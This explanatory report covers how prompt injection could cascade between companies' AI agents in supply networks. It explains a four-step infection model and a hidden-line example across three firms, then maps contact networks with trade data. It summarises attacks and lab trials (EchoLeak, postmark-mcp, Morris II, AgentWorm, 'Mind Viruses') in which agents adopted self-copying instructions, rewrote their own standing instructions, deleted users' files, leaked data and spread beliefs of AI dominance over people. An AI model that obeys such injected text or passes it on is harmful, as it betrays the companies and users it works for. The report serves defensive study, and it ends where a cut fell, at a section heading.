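# How injected instructions could spread between companies' AI agents in a supply network

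## Company agents, injected instructions and what it takes to spread

A supply network is a set of companies that buy from, sell to and carry goods for one another. They coordinate through purchase orders, confirmations, shipping notices, invoices and a lot of ordinary email about missing items. People and fixed-rule software used to handle all these messages. Companies now give some of this work to AI agents, and in some places one company's agent exchanges messages with another's.

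A language model can mistake text in a message for an instruction, and an agent built on that model may then repeat the text in its own messages. If the next company's agent makes the same mistake, the instruction spreads further without the attacker sending another message. An instruction cascade is the spread of an injected instruction from agent to agent in this way. Whether one could run through a supply network depends on which agents are in contact, what they read and what they send on.

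### What agents do in buying, invoicing and freight

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can read messages and take actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's Gradient Institute, divides the loop into planning the next step, acting with the available tools and observing the result. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as sending an email or entering an order, and feeds the results back as new input. The same software can hold an action until a person approves it.

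In purchasing, agents collect bids and negotiate. Pactum's *Introducing the World to Autonomous Negotiations*, an undated company page, describes software that emails a supplier, asks it questions and settles contract terms by chat. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers within preset limits, according to Reid and colleagues. The business-software company SAP offers one agent that onboards new suppliers and another that automatically issues order confirmations. Its Business Network Assistant, which coordinates such agents, is one of the assistants SAP is releasing in phases through 2026.

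SAP's *Agentic AI helps automate work, cut costs in procurement* describes an invoicing case in which a supplier emails about a late payment. An agent reads the email and asks sub-agents to check that the goods arrived, the invoice is eligible and nobody has paid it yet. By the time the agent gives an employee a choice of actions, several agents have worked on the supplier's claims and no person has made a decision.

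Freight runs on email and phone calls, and AI agents now handle much of both. *AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson*, published by the National Association of Manufacturers, describes two agents at the large American freight broker. One reads customers' emails, fetches missing details and creates the order in under 90 seconds, where customers once waited up to four hours. The other reads emails from carriers that have space on their trucks. In January 2026 C.H. Robinson announced two more agents, one that phones carriers about missed pickups and one that decides what to do next. Together they can handle 100 calls and 100 decisions at once. At the freight company Circle Logistics, agents from HappyRobot give carriers load details, negotiate rates and confirm bookings.

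All these agents take in outsiders' words, which is enough to expose them to an injected instruction. The instruction can spread further only if the agent's own messages reach another agent.

### The two protocols

Two open standards cover most of the relevant technology. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out how an agent connects to tools, meaning databases, applications and other services. Agent2Agent (A2A) sets out how agents find one another, hand over tasks and return results.

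An A2A exchange starts with an agent card, a structured description of what an agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result, and no person has to arrange the handover. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and then gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open technical projects. The first stable version followed in March 2026 and added signed cards, so that an agent can check whose card it is reading. In August the project moved to a body within the Linux Foundation, as Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) records. The agent that hands over a task sees nothing of the other agent's model, memory or tools. A signature therefore identifies the card's publisher and gives no assurance about what that publisher's agent has been reading. (The protocol's other weaknesses matter mainly for the design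 of barriers.)

Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which A2A works across organisations and MCP connects agents to internal tools. In freight, MCP already connects companies too. Shipwell (2026) launched an MCP server that lets customers' and partners' AI assistants operate its transport management system. The customer's agent uses this system as a tool, but the shipment records in it may contain remarks typed by a carrier that the customer has never dealt with. Anyone who maps contacts between companies by counting A2A connections will miss these routes, as well as email, which needs neither protocol.

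### How often the other side is an agent too

The best count comes from Keelvar, which sells software for running supplier bids. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, by its founder, Holland, reports figures from the platform up to July 2026. Buyers' agents ran 90% of sourcing events (rounds of inviting bids and choosing among them). Suppliers' agents first bid in December 2025, in 74 events. In July 2026 they bid in 1,420, about 8% of all events on the platform. That was nearly triple the June figure, and Holland considers the three-month average of almost 670 a fairer measure. He predicts that the share will exceed 50% by the end of 2027, though his company sells the product.

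These suppliers encode their pricing rules once, and the software then computes a bid for each request. The bids consist of structured, validated data with almost no room for an injected sentence, though a free-text remarks field would change that. The largest published count of machine-to-machine trade therefore covers the kind of message least able to carry an instruction. It is also unclear how many of the bidding agents contain a language model.

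There is much less evidence of agents exchanging free text between companies. The trade publication Cloud Wars relayed an example from Google Cloud in which the meat producer Tyson Foods and the distributor Gordon Food Service share product data and sales leads between agents over A2A. *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (Осипов, 2026) reports a deal between a Russian and an Indian agent, announced in late November and presented as Russia's first cross-border deal between agents. That it made news suggests such deals are not routine. In freight, *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations*, by the IBM consultants Roy and Das (2026), describes agents passing quotes, bookings and invoices to one another as something still to come, and IBM's own work on it is at the proposal stage.

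More than 150 organisations back the A2A standard, three times as many as in April 2025, but an organisation can back a standard without connecting to anyone. The Linux Foundation lists supply chains among the sectors where A2A is in use. Some production use, though, is within a single company. For example, an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation describes how Eon, a cloud data company, uses A2A to link parts of its own assistant.

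Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents, even internally, with coding the main exception. They name online marketplaces, insurance, financial services and agent start-ups as the sectors, so freight and manufacturing may look different. They report that, in the two cases closest to supply networks, Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers and HappyRobot's agents talk to carriers that are still largely human.

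Companies' agents probably interact more than declared links suggest. C.H. Robinson's email agent will process a carrier's message whether a dispatcher or the carrier's own agent wrote it, so two agents can exchange messages without either company having planned it. Nobody has published a count of these unplanned pairings. As of late 2026, agent-to-agent trade between companies is growing fast from a small base in structured bidding, but it is unmeasured in the free-text channels that matter most for the spread of injected instructions.

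### Why a message can act as an instruction

A language model receives everything as one run of text: the operator's standing instructions, the current task, the conversation so far, and any email or document the agent has just opened. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. Models have a strong tendency to follow this training, but nothing in the model enforces it as a rule. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) traces several kinds of attack on agents to this one cause, the lack of "a reliable separation between data and instructions".

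Older electronic ordering is less vulnerable to injected instructions because it is more rigid. Electronic data interchange (EDI), the long-standing format for orders between companies, puts the quantity in one field and the price in another, and the receiving program handles each only as a programmer specified. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else’s* (2026), introducing a trial with four supplier agents and one buyer, points out that EDI orders already commit money with nobody watching. This works because people set the terms beforehand. Companies use agents for messages that don't fit fixed fields, and the flexible reading that makes agents useful for those messages also lets a stray sentence redirect them.

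Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the person talking to the agent supplies the text, as when a customer tries to argue a service agent out of its employer's rules. In the indirect form, a third party plants the text in something the agent will read while working for somebody else. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection as the work of a third party, which covers only the indirect form, and calls resistance to it a hard, open problem. Cascades consist mostly of indirect injection because the attacker is no longer part of the conversation after the first company.

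The distinction is less clear between trading partners. A supplier's agent is supposed to act on some requests from a customer's agent, such as confirming a date, resending an invoice or splitting a delivery. It cannot refuse every request that arrives in a message, as an agent summarising web pages perhaps could. It has to judge which requests a customer may properly make, which depends on the business relationship as much as on the text.

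Screening messages for injected text runs into the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts. Filtering out such attacks is roughly the same task as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But one 2025 attack email worked in half of test runs when the user had asked for a broad search through the day's mail. These results don't measure how often agents infect one another, which would take separate experiments.

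### The four steps of an instruction cascade

An infected agent is one that has adopted an injected instruction and passes it on in its own output. A hop is one transfer of the instruction from an infected agent to another agent. Each hop takes four steps.

1. The text arrives. It may come in an email, a remark on an invoice, a tool's response or a task from another agent. The receiving agent has to take in the wording itself, so a channel that delivers only validated numbers stops the instruction here.
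2. The agent adopts it. The agent treats the text as something to carry out, alongside its real task or in place of it.
3. The agent stores it or keeps it in context. Context is the text in front of the model during the current task, and for a quick reply that may be long enough. Stored text lasts longer. Lotfi and Karim cite an attack called AgentPoison, in which poisoned entries making up less than 0.1% of an agent's memory were enough to steer what it did later. Such entries persist across sessions and can affect any later task that retrieves them.
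4. The agent sends it to someone new. A reply to the agent that supplied the instruction infects nobody further. The infected agent needs a reason, or at least the permission, to write to a third party.

The probability that one exposure leads to a hop is the product of the four steps' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For illustration, if each step succeeded half the time, about 6% of exposures would lead to a hop. Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the result, so a company defending itself can focus on whichever is cheapest to reduce.

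### A delivery query passes through two companies

Suppose a furniture maker buys hinges from a distributor, which ships them with a carrier. The furniture maker emails the distributor to ask where its hinges are. Somebody has added a line to that email that a person looking at the screen would not notice, but that an agent reads along with the rest. The line's only instruction is for every reader to quote the line in full, so it can do no harm beyond making emails longer.

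The distributor's service agent opens the query, which contains a legitimate request to locate the hinges, and treats the hidden line as a second request. It looks up the order, finds that the goods have left the warehouse, and adds a note to the order record that quotes the hidden line. Then it emails the carrier to ask where the truck is, and quotes the line again.

The carrier's dispatch agent reads this email and also adopts the line, which completes the first hop between companies. Its reply to the distributor quotes the line back to an agent that already has it, so this has no new effect. If the truck belongs to a subcontractor, the dispatch agent may have to write to that firm too, which would expose another company. The note also remains on the distributor's order record. A week later, a different agent at the distributor opens the record to prepare the invoice and reads the line,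 although no outsider has sent anything since.

The chain could have broken in several places. A dispatch agent that takes only the order number from the email and replies with a time would not pass the instruction on. An employee who approves outgoing mail might notice the strange quotation, or might miss it if it is still invisible. However, an agent that ignores the instruction but forwards the whole email thread still delivers it to the next reader. That agent is not infected by the definition above, so a test that checks only whether each agent obeys would not detect that it passed the instruction on.

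Replace the harmless line with a request for price lists or a changed delivery address and the route stays the same.

### One victim, a copying instruction, a bad package

News coverage and security papers often group together three kinds of event that spread in quite different ways.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let a crafted email make Copilot send out sensitive material without the user doing anything. This kind of injection can do serious damage, but it affects only the agent that reads it, so an attacker who wants to hit ten companies has to reach each one.

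In their 2024 Prompt Infection experiments, Lee and Tiwari studied an instruction that copies itself. Each agent that receives it passes it to the agents it deals with, and Lotfi and Karim report that this happened even when the agents did not share all their communication. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility that a compromised agent rewords the instruction as it passes it on, much as some computer viruses alter themselves. Of the three kinds, only this self-copying one can produce an instruction cascade.

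Malicious code in a software package can work even if no model follows an injected instruction. The package postmark-mcp, a tool that agents used to send email, behaved properly for fifteen releases. Then its publisher added a single line that copied every outgoing message to an attacker. By Lotfi and Karim's account, it had reached hundreds of organisations before its removal. Every copy came from one source through an ordinary software update, and no victim infected another. The attack's reach depends on how many companies installed the package. Withdrawing the package stops the attack, whereas withdrawing one email does not stop an instruction that agents are already copying.

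An attack can start from a single source and become a cascade once agents pass it on. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a shared tool whose responses start to carry instructions. Some of the agents that use the tool summarise those responses for agents at partner companies, and the summaries include the instructions.

### Who governs the agents on both sides

What a company can do about the spread of injected instructions depends on who sets the rules for the agents involved. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds two agents when they interact.

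Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can inspect or stop all of them. C.H. Robinson's pair of agents for missed pickups appears to be an example. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, set by the participants or by a mediator such as a platform. Each organisation controls only its own agents, and an infection can cross from one organisation to another without either seeing the whole path. An open environment has no central authority, and an agent has to distrust unfamiliar agents.

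Reid and colleagues place supply networks mainly in the federated tier. Their examples include freight brokers' booking agents and a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement.

That placement fits a shared platform such as a freight or procurement portal, where one operator sets terms for every participant and may be able to see all the traffic. It fits the rest of a supply network less well, because most trading relationships rest on contracts between two companies. The distributor has contracts with both the furniture maker and the carrier, but those two have probably never exchanged a document. The hidden line went from one to the other across two properly governed links, and no agreement covered the whole route. An email from an unknown carrier offering a truck comes from the open tier, but it arrives in the same inbox as messages from companies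 that have been partners for ten years.

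## Mapping which companies' agents can pass messages to each other

A contact network maps which agents can put text in front of which others, including by routes that contracts don't show, like the one the hidden line took from the furniture maker to the carrier. Any estimate of how far an instruction could spread starts from this map.

### Drawing the map

A company can map its own surroundings in four steps.

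1. List every agent that reads text from outside the company. Include agents that see the text second-hand, for example in an order record that another agent filled in.
2. List every agent that sends text out, whether by email, through a portal or in a field that a partner's software displays.
3. Draw an arrow from agent A to agent B wherever text that A writes can end up in B's context. Add the return arrow only if text can also travel back. A system that answers each order with a bare acceptance code gets no return arrow.
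4. Write on each arrow how many messages containing free text pass along it in a typical week.

For the distributor in the hinge example, this produces six arrows. Two connect the furniture maker's agent and the distributor's service agent, one in each direction, and two more connect the service agent and the carrier's dispatch agent. A fifth runs inside the distributor, from the service agent to the invoicing agent, because both use the order record. The last runs from the invoicing agent to the furniture maker. Without the internal arrow, the map would not show how the hidden line could reach an invoice a week later.

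Each link between companies should be weighted by the number of messages it carries, because each message gives an infected agent another chance to pass the instruction on. The value of the trade is a poor substitute, since a power company that pays one very large invoice a month gives an instruction few chances to spread. In *Italian Business-to-Business Invoicing Data*, Astuti and Piras (2026) studied the electronic invoices that incorporated Italian companies sent one another in 2019. They found that service companies stood out as buyers by number of trading links, and utilities by the amount of money spent.

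Most of the entries come from four kinds of record. Supplier master data, the purchasing system's file of approved suppliers, gives partners' names and contact details but may omit companies the buyer deals with but never pays, such as a supplier's carrier. Electronic order links show which partners exchange structured messages, and their field definitions show whether any field accepts free text. Mail logs show who wrote to whom and how often, and supply most of the weights. An agent registry lists a company's agents and the mailboxes and systems each one can read or write to.

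Many registries will have gaps. Reid and colleagues point out that everyday office software now gives agents to non-technical staff by default, so an agent may be reading supplier emails without the IT department's approval. Comparing the registry with a list of all software accounts that have access to company mailboxes can help find missing agents.

The partner's side is harder to map because a company may not know whether a person or an agent reads its messages. The company can mark each outside contact as an agent, a person or unknown, then draw the map twice, treating the unknowns first as agents and then as people. It needs to find out more only if the two maps lead to different decisions, and it can start by asking the partners it exchanges the most messages with.

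Whoever draws the map also has to decide whether each dot stands for a company or an agent. *Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024) describes a similar choice for Japanese factories and offices, where several links between individual sites count as one on a company-level map. One dot per company is enough if its agents all read the same records. Agents that share nothing need separate dots, because combining them would add routes to the map that don't exist.

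### Routes that the records miss

A shared inbox has several readers at one address. Mail to an orders address may go to a purchasing agent, an invoicing agent and two employees, while the mail log shows only one recipient. Forwarding rules add readers the sender didn't choose.

Portals create the same kind of link as Shipwell's shipment records. The writer and the reader never exchange a message, so the link doesn't appear in either company's mail log.

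A single shared document can add many links. Suppose a buyer keeps a forecast spreadsheet that it and its 20 suppliers can all edit, and each of the 21 companies has an agent that opens it. Each company can then write text that the other 20 companies' agents will read, so this one file adds 420 arrows. Reid and colleagues found that agents inside companies already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, even where nobody has deliberately connected them.

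An agent's memory can pass text between partners who dealt with it at different times. If an agent saves a note from one carrier and retrieves it a month later while writing to another, the first carrier's words may reach the second. Few people reading the log would connect the two emails, because they are so far apart.

Unplanned links can exist even where systems are meant to be separate. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, audited public set-ups for testing agents and found that some supposedly separate runs could pass information to each other through shared infrastructure.

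A company can look for links missing from its map by putting a unique, harmless, made-up reference in the remarks field of a test order. It then searches for that reference in its own records and outgoing mail, and asks a few partners to search theirs. Each place where the reference appears is on a route that text can take. Not finding it is weaker evidence that no route exists, because an agent may leave out one remark and copy the next.

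The map also goes out of date. Some agents can follow a web link from a partner or connect to a new tool during a task, which creates routes that nobody planned when setting the agent up. A map of such agents has to be updated far more often than a supplier list.

### Three maps of the same companies

The contact network is easy to confuse with two other maps, one showing who ships goods to whom and one showing which companies rely on the same model, tool or platform.

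An instruction cascade follows the message map, while a disruption cascade, the spread of missed deliveries and lost production, follows the goods map, so each needs its own map. If an infected agent at the furniture maker sends a hundred strange emails to a software vendor, the vendor's agent may become infected, but no hinges arrive late as a result. If the hinge factory's only contact with the distributor is a set of numeric order fields, the factory is safe from the distributor's infected agent, but it still loses sales if the distributor stops ordering.

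An injected instruction that works on one company's agent will probably work on another's if both use the same model, but sharing a model doesn't give the two companies a way to pass text to each other. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The evaluation didn't test injected instructions, so it only suggests how much the models' susceptibility to them overlaps. A company usually can't tell which models its partners use unless a contract requires them to disclose it.

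Shared technology therefore affects how likely an injected instruction is to spread along existing links. It can also let an attacker hit many companies at once from a single source, as happened with the postmark-mcp package. Drawing a shared model on the message map as a link between all its users would add thousands of infection paths that don't exist.

A freight platform belongs in the contact network because its agent exchanges messages with many companies. It also belongs on a map of which companies rely on each other, because its failure could delay many companies' deliveries. Italian companies' electronic invoices pass through one central system run by the tax office, but if that system only routes them, it has no agent to infect. An agent added to read and summarise the invoices would have more contacts than any company in the country.

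### What records of real trade show

A company can rarely see beyond its own partners, so it has to infer the rest of the network from studies of national trade. These studies map sales between companies, including many sales of services.

Fujiwara and Aoyama (2008), in *Large-scale structure of a nation-wide production network*, traced links from supplier to customer among about a million Japanese companies. They found that 46% of the connected companies formed a core in which every company had a route to every other. Such loops arise when, for instance, a steelmaker buys machines whose makers buy steel. Another 18% of companies led into the core, 32% led out of it and the remaining 4% were attached in other ways. In Italy the core contains 60% of companies. Supply networks are therefore more tangled than a series of tiers from raw materials to parts makers to manufacturer, and being three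 tiers away from a compromised supplier offers little protection because there may be a shorter route.

Most companies have few trading partners, but a small number have a great many. Among Italian companies that sell to other companies, three quarters have 30 customers or fewer, but the top 1% have at least 633, which pulls the average up to 58. Highly connected companies in the Japanese data include Toyota and Hitachi, which have very many suppliers, and general traders and wholesalers, which have very many customers.

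Hubs matter even more than these counts suggest because they are part of so many trading relationships. In Fujiwara and Aoyama's data, the average Japanese company has eight partners, but their figures imply that the company at one end of a randomly chosen relationship has about 380 on average. An instruction that leaves a small supplier therefore has a good chance of reaching a hub within one or two hops.

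Bacilieri, Borsos and colleagues compared national datasets in *Firm-level production networks* (2026) and found that the biggest sellers have roughly ten times as many customers as the biggest buyers have suppliers. A hub is therefore likely to be most widely exposed through the agents that answer customers and send invoices, although purchasing agents get more attention.

Paths between companies are short. In Japan the average distance was 4.6 steps, and the longest was 22. In Italy the typical distance was just under four steps, and almost all pairs of connected companies were within six. An injected instruction would have to succeed at every step, so a short path gives it an opportunity to spread but doesn't guarantee that it will.

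Suppliers of the same company rarely trade with each other. In Japan, two companies that shared a partner were partners in only 0.19% of cases, about a tenth of the rate expected if companies with the same numbers of partners were linked at random. Text from one supplier will therefore mostly reach another through their shared buyer or a platform, so there are few places to monitor.

Estimates of how many partners an average company has vary widely between the studies, mostly because countries collect their data differently.

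| Data | Companies | Links | Average suppliers per company | Which links count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2006 | 1.01 million | 4.04 million | 4.0 | Up to 24 key suppliers and 24 key customers named by each company |
| Japan, 2016 | 1.25 million | 5.49 million | 4.4 | Key partners, from the same credit agency |
| Estonia, 2019 | 0.10 million | 0.86 million | 8.3 | Sales from €1,000 a month |
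| Belgium, 2014 | 0.32 million | 8.9 million | 27.7 | Sales from €250 |
| Hungary, 2021 | 0.49 million | 18.7 million | 37.9 | Sales from about €2.50 |
| Italy, 2019 | 1.64 million | 59.1 million | 36.0 | All electronic invoices |

The 2016 figures for Japan come from *Characterization of the community structure in a large-scale production network in Japan* (2017). Astuti and Piras compiled most of the other rows. They list Estonia's data as complete, but Bacilieri and colleagues report the €1,000 cut-off, which would explain the low average. Where the data are complete, companies average around 40 suppliers and 40 customers.

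A company that maps only its fifty largest suppliers repeats the mistake in miniature, since its agents read the small suppliers' emails too.

### How the message map departs from the goods map

Goods travel from supplier to customer, but queries and replies go both ways. In the Japanese data, 99% of companies belong to a single connected piece if the direction of the links is ignored, while 46% of the companies in that piece are in the core. So if every company had an agent and every trading link carried free text in both directions, an instruction from almost any company could in principle reach almost any other.

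The two maps also contain different companies. A manufacturer exchanges messages with freight brokers, customs agents and suppliers whose bids it turned down, though they may never sell it goods. Some of its largest suppliers may send it only structured order data.

Reisch, Heiler and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring supply networks from mobile phone data*, measured the overlap between supply links and one kind of message, phone calls between companies. They matched about four months of call records from one provider in a medium-sized European country to a survey in which more than 5,900 companies named up to ten critical suppliers and up to ten critical customers. Of the pairs that had phoned each other, 19% had a supply link in the survey, and 27% of the pairs with a supply link had phoned each other.

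Both figures are probably too low, since the survey left out less critical partners and the call data came from only one of several phone providers. They are still far above chance, as only 0.2% of all pairs of companies in the call data had phoned each other. The overlap also grew with the amount of contact. About 90% of pairs that talked for more than a minute a day on average had a supply link, though this result rests on as few as 14 pairs. Heavy contact therefore seems to be a good sign of trade. But companies also have occasional contact with all sorts of other companies, and a map drawn from purchase records would miss many of these, even though one message can be enough to deliver an instruction.

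Nobody has made the same comparison for messages between agents. For now, a map of those messages must be much sparser than the phone map or the goods map, because a link counts only if there are agents at both ends. The best-known users of agents, such as Walmart and C.H. Robinson, are large companies, and large companies trade mostly with small ones. A small supplier where a person still reads the mail can't connect the agents of two large customers. That could change quickly as small companies adopt agents, since any supplier with two large customers could then link them.

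### An example with 45 members

A small invented network makes the later calculations easier to follow. It has four buyers, which could be furniture makers, and 40 suppliers. Each buyer has 20 suppliers and each supplier has two buyers, so there are 80 trading relationships. A freight platform is in contact with all 44 companies.

| Member | Number | Contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 4 | 20 suppliers and the platform: 21 |
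| Supplier | 40 | 2 buyers and the platform: 3 |
| Freight platform | 1 | All 44 companies: 44 |

The network has 124 contacts in total, or 248 arrows, because text can pass both ways along each contact. Every member has one agent, and all the arrows have equal weight. The average member has 5.5 contacts, and the network's largest eigenvalue, which sets its epidemic threshold, is 10.

On the goods map, the same companies have only 80 arrows, each from a supplier to a buyer. The platform arranges trucks and neither makes nor buys furniture parts, so it would appear there only as a service the deliveries depend on. The shared-technology map would depend on which models the 45 agents used. If 30 of them used the same model, 435 pairs would share its weaknesses, whether or not they exchanged messages.

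Like real trade, the example has a few hubs surrounded by small partners and no direct links between suppliers. But it is far more compact, because the platform puts every member within two steps of every other, compared with about four steps in the national data. Its suppliers also have only two customers each, which is low for a real supplier. The example models a cluster of companies around one busy portal better than a whole economy.

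## Estimating how often one agent infects the next

A map of contacts shows where text can go. To estimate how far an instruction would spread, we also need a transmission probability for each arrow, the chance that an infected agent infects that contact while it remains infected. The best figures come from laboratory trials in which researchers deliberately infect one agent and count how many others it infects. The trials define infection in different ways, so their headline rates can't serve directly as transmission probabilities.

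The first demonstrations, in 2024, showed that self-copying was possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen. Morris II was an email that copied itself between email assistants. An assistant stored the email in its database and later retrieved it while writing an answer with GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. The answer then carried stolen data and the instruction into the next user's database (Schneier on Security, 2024). The researchers had built the email system for the test, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. Agent Smith spread a doctored image between pairs of simulated agents, and Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection did the same with text. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some of the early systems a shared memory stored incoming material unchanged, so the software made the copies and no agent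 had to be persuaded to pass anything on.

### 2,250 trials on OpenClaw agents

The largest set of trials used OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on its owner's computer and connects it to messaging services. More than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) set up OpenClaw agents with default settings on an isolated network and had an infected agent try to infect a clean one. The instruction travelled by one of three routes: a direct message, a link to a web page, or an add-on that the infected agent recommended. The researchers tested each route with three harmful actions and five models, running each of the 45 combinations 50 times.

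A trial succeeded only if the clean agent wrote the injected instruction into its own standing instructions, carried out the harmful action after a restart, and then included the injected instruction in its answer to a routine message. This happened in 63% of trials.

| Model | Direct message | Web link | Add-on | All routes | Copied the instruction onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 66% | 91% | 84% | 95% |
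| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71% | 73% | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 39% | 90% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 39% | 42% | 87% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31% | 37% | 53% | 40% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 51% | 82% | 63% | 73% |

The add-on route was the most successful overall, and only Kimi-K2.5 resisted it much. Direct messages are closer to what companies' agents exchange, and their success rates varied most between models, from 31% to 96%. Models that resisted mostly did so at the first step, by refusing to edit their own standing instructions. When attacks on Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 failed, the cause was usually a technical error in the model's output rather than a refusal, so a model that complied as readily but made fewer errors would be infected even more often.

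The last column, which averages 73%, matters more for an instruction cascade than the headline figure. An agent that stores the instruction and passes it on is infected even if it never carries out the harmful action, in which case a company that looks only for damage would miss it. The gap between the two figures is widest for Kimi-K2.5, which often stored the instruction and later refused the harmful command, but still passed the instruction on in 55% of trials.

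In 90 further trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times, and the instruction was still in place after every restart. None of the agents noticed and removed it. The transmission probability covers the whole time an agent stays infected, so an agent whose infection never wears off has many chances to infect each contact.

Extra attempts helped the attacker less than one might expect. In the trials, the infected agent could make up to three attempts, each a conversation of up to eight turns. The first attempt succeeded in 46% of trials on average, and later attempts raised the success rate to 63%. If attempts were independent, GLM-5's rate would have risen from 48% after one attempt to 86% after three, but it rose only to 56%. Kimi-K2.5's rate would have risen from 22% to 53%, but it reached only 40%. An agent that has resisted an instruction once is evidently more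 likely than average to resist it again.

Zhang and colleagues then let the infection spread unaided through chains of up to five hops, with 30 chains for each route. The infection succeeded on 96% of hops by add-on, and the average chain reached 4.8 hops. The figures were 86% and 4.1 by web link, and 74% and 3.0 by direct message. If every hop had a 96% chance of success, about four chains in five would complete all five hops, compared with about one in five at 74%. The chains appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to infect, so these rates lie near the top of the range across models.

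Direct-message chains weakened because each agent had to write the instruction out again. Each new version was vaguer and sounded less official, until an agent ignored it. The web page and the add-on stayed the same from one agent to the next.

How often the add-on attack succeeds also depends on the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, which scans add-ons before installing them and reads their full text only when a task calls for it. With Minimax-M2.5 as the model, the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw.

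### Beliefs and actions that pass from agent to agent

Papadopoulos and colleagues, all at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, studied agents that spread an idea in ordinary conversation. In their first experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and each ran for 30 turns. The researchers infected one agent through its standing instructions and allowed it only to send messages to the others. The instructions promoted one of four beliefs. Two were harmless, a love of whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two were the dominance of one country over the rest and of AI over people.

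To judge whether an agent was infected, the researchers warned it at the end that it was about to lose its context and gave it a last turn to write in its memory file. Another language model scored the file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted the agent as infected only if the file scored 3, meaning it clearly advocated the belief. They had also tried scoring the whole conversation and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods too noisy.

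The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The harmless beliefs spread much more widely, although agents on DeepSeek V3.2 failed to record the one about AI welfare, apparently because they were unable to rather than because they were unconvinced.

This first experiment is better evidence of how often agents adopt a belief than of how often they pass it on, because the agent that the researchers had infected did much of the spreading itself. The belief spread much less when it had to go through an intermediary. The second experiment is more useful for estimating a cascade between companies.

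In that experiment, two agents met, exchanged messages for a few turns and then lost their context, so an instruction could survive only in files. Each newly infected agent then met clean ones, for up to ten hops. Following every infection would soon have required thousands of agents, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of meetings that led to an infection is an estimate of the probability of infection per meeting at that hop.

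Besides beliefs, the chains carried four instructions to act: write a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly mark other people's program files, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. An agent counted as infected if it performed the action and stored directions for spreading it further. An automated search had tuned the instructions by keeping the versions that spread best over two hops. All four spread on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly level.

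The researchers broke the meetings down by where the infected agent had stored the instruction.

| Infected agent | Infected the other agent | Failed to pass the instruction on | The other agent resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, instruction in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, instruction in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

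About 88% of the later agents belong to the middle row, because the agents in this experiment could edit their own standing instructions, which the model reads at the start of every session. An instruction in any other file took effect only if the agent opened that file and took it seriously, and two thirds of the time the agent never tried to spread it. Storage and sending, the third and fourth steps of a hop, can therefore limit spread as much as how easily the agent is fooled.

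### Which models resisted, and why harmless content spread better

In the action trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even the agent the researchers had infected refused the instruction, deleted it from its own settings and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were empty. Both models treated self-copying as a warning sign, whatever the instruction asked for.

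Newer and more capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions. GPT-5.4 was immune to the belief in AI dominance but about as easy to infect with the action instructions as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Estimates of transmission probability based on a model's general ability, or on its refusal of one kind of attack, could therefore be badly wrong.

Harmful content spread less well because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. An agent that recognises the content as harmful refuses to adopt it and so doesn't pass it on. In the chains, no harmful belief spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. An instruction to steal secrets also failed completely on that model, even after several attempts to tune it, but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

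However, the instruction to delete a user's files did spread on Claude Haiku 4.5, because the agents took the deletion for useful housekeeping. The model's protection depends on recognising the harm, and in trade a harmful request can look just like a routine one. Refusal training therefore probably protects a company less against such requests than the trials with openly harmful beliefs suggest.

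### What happens to an instruction over many hops

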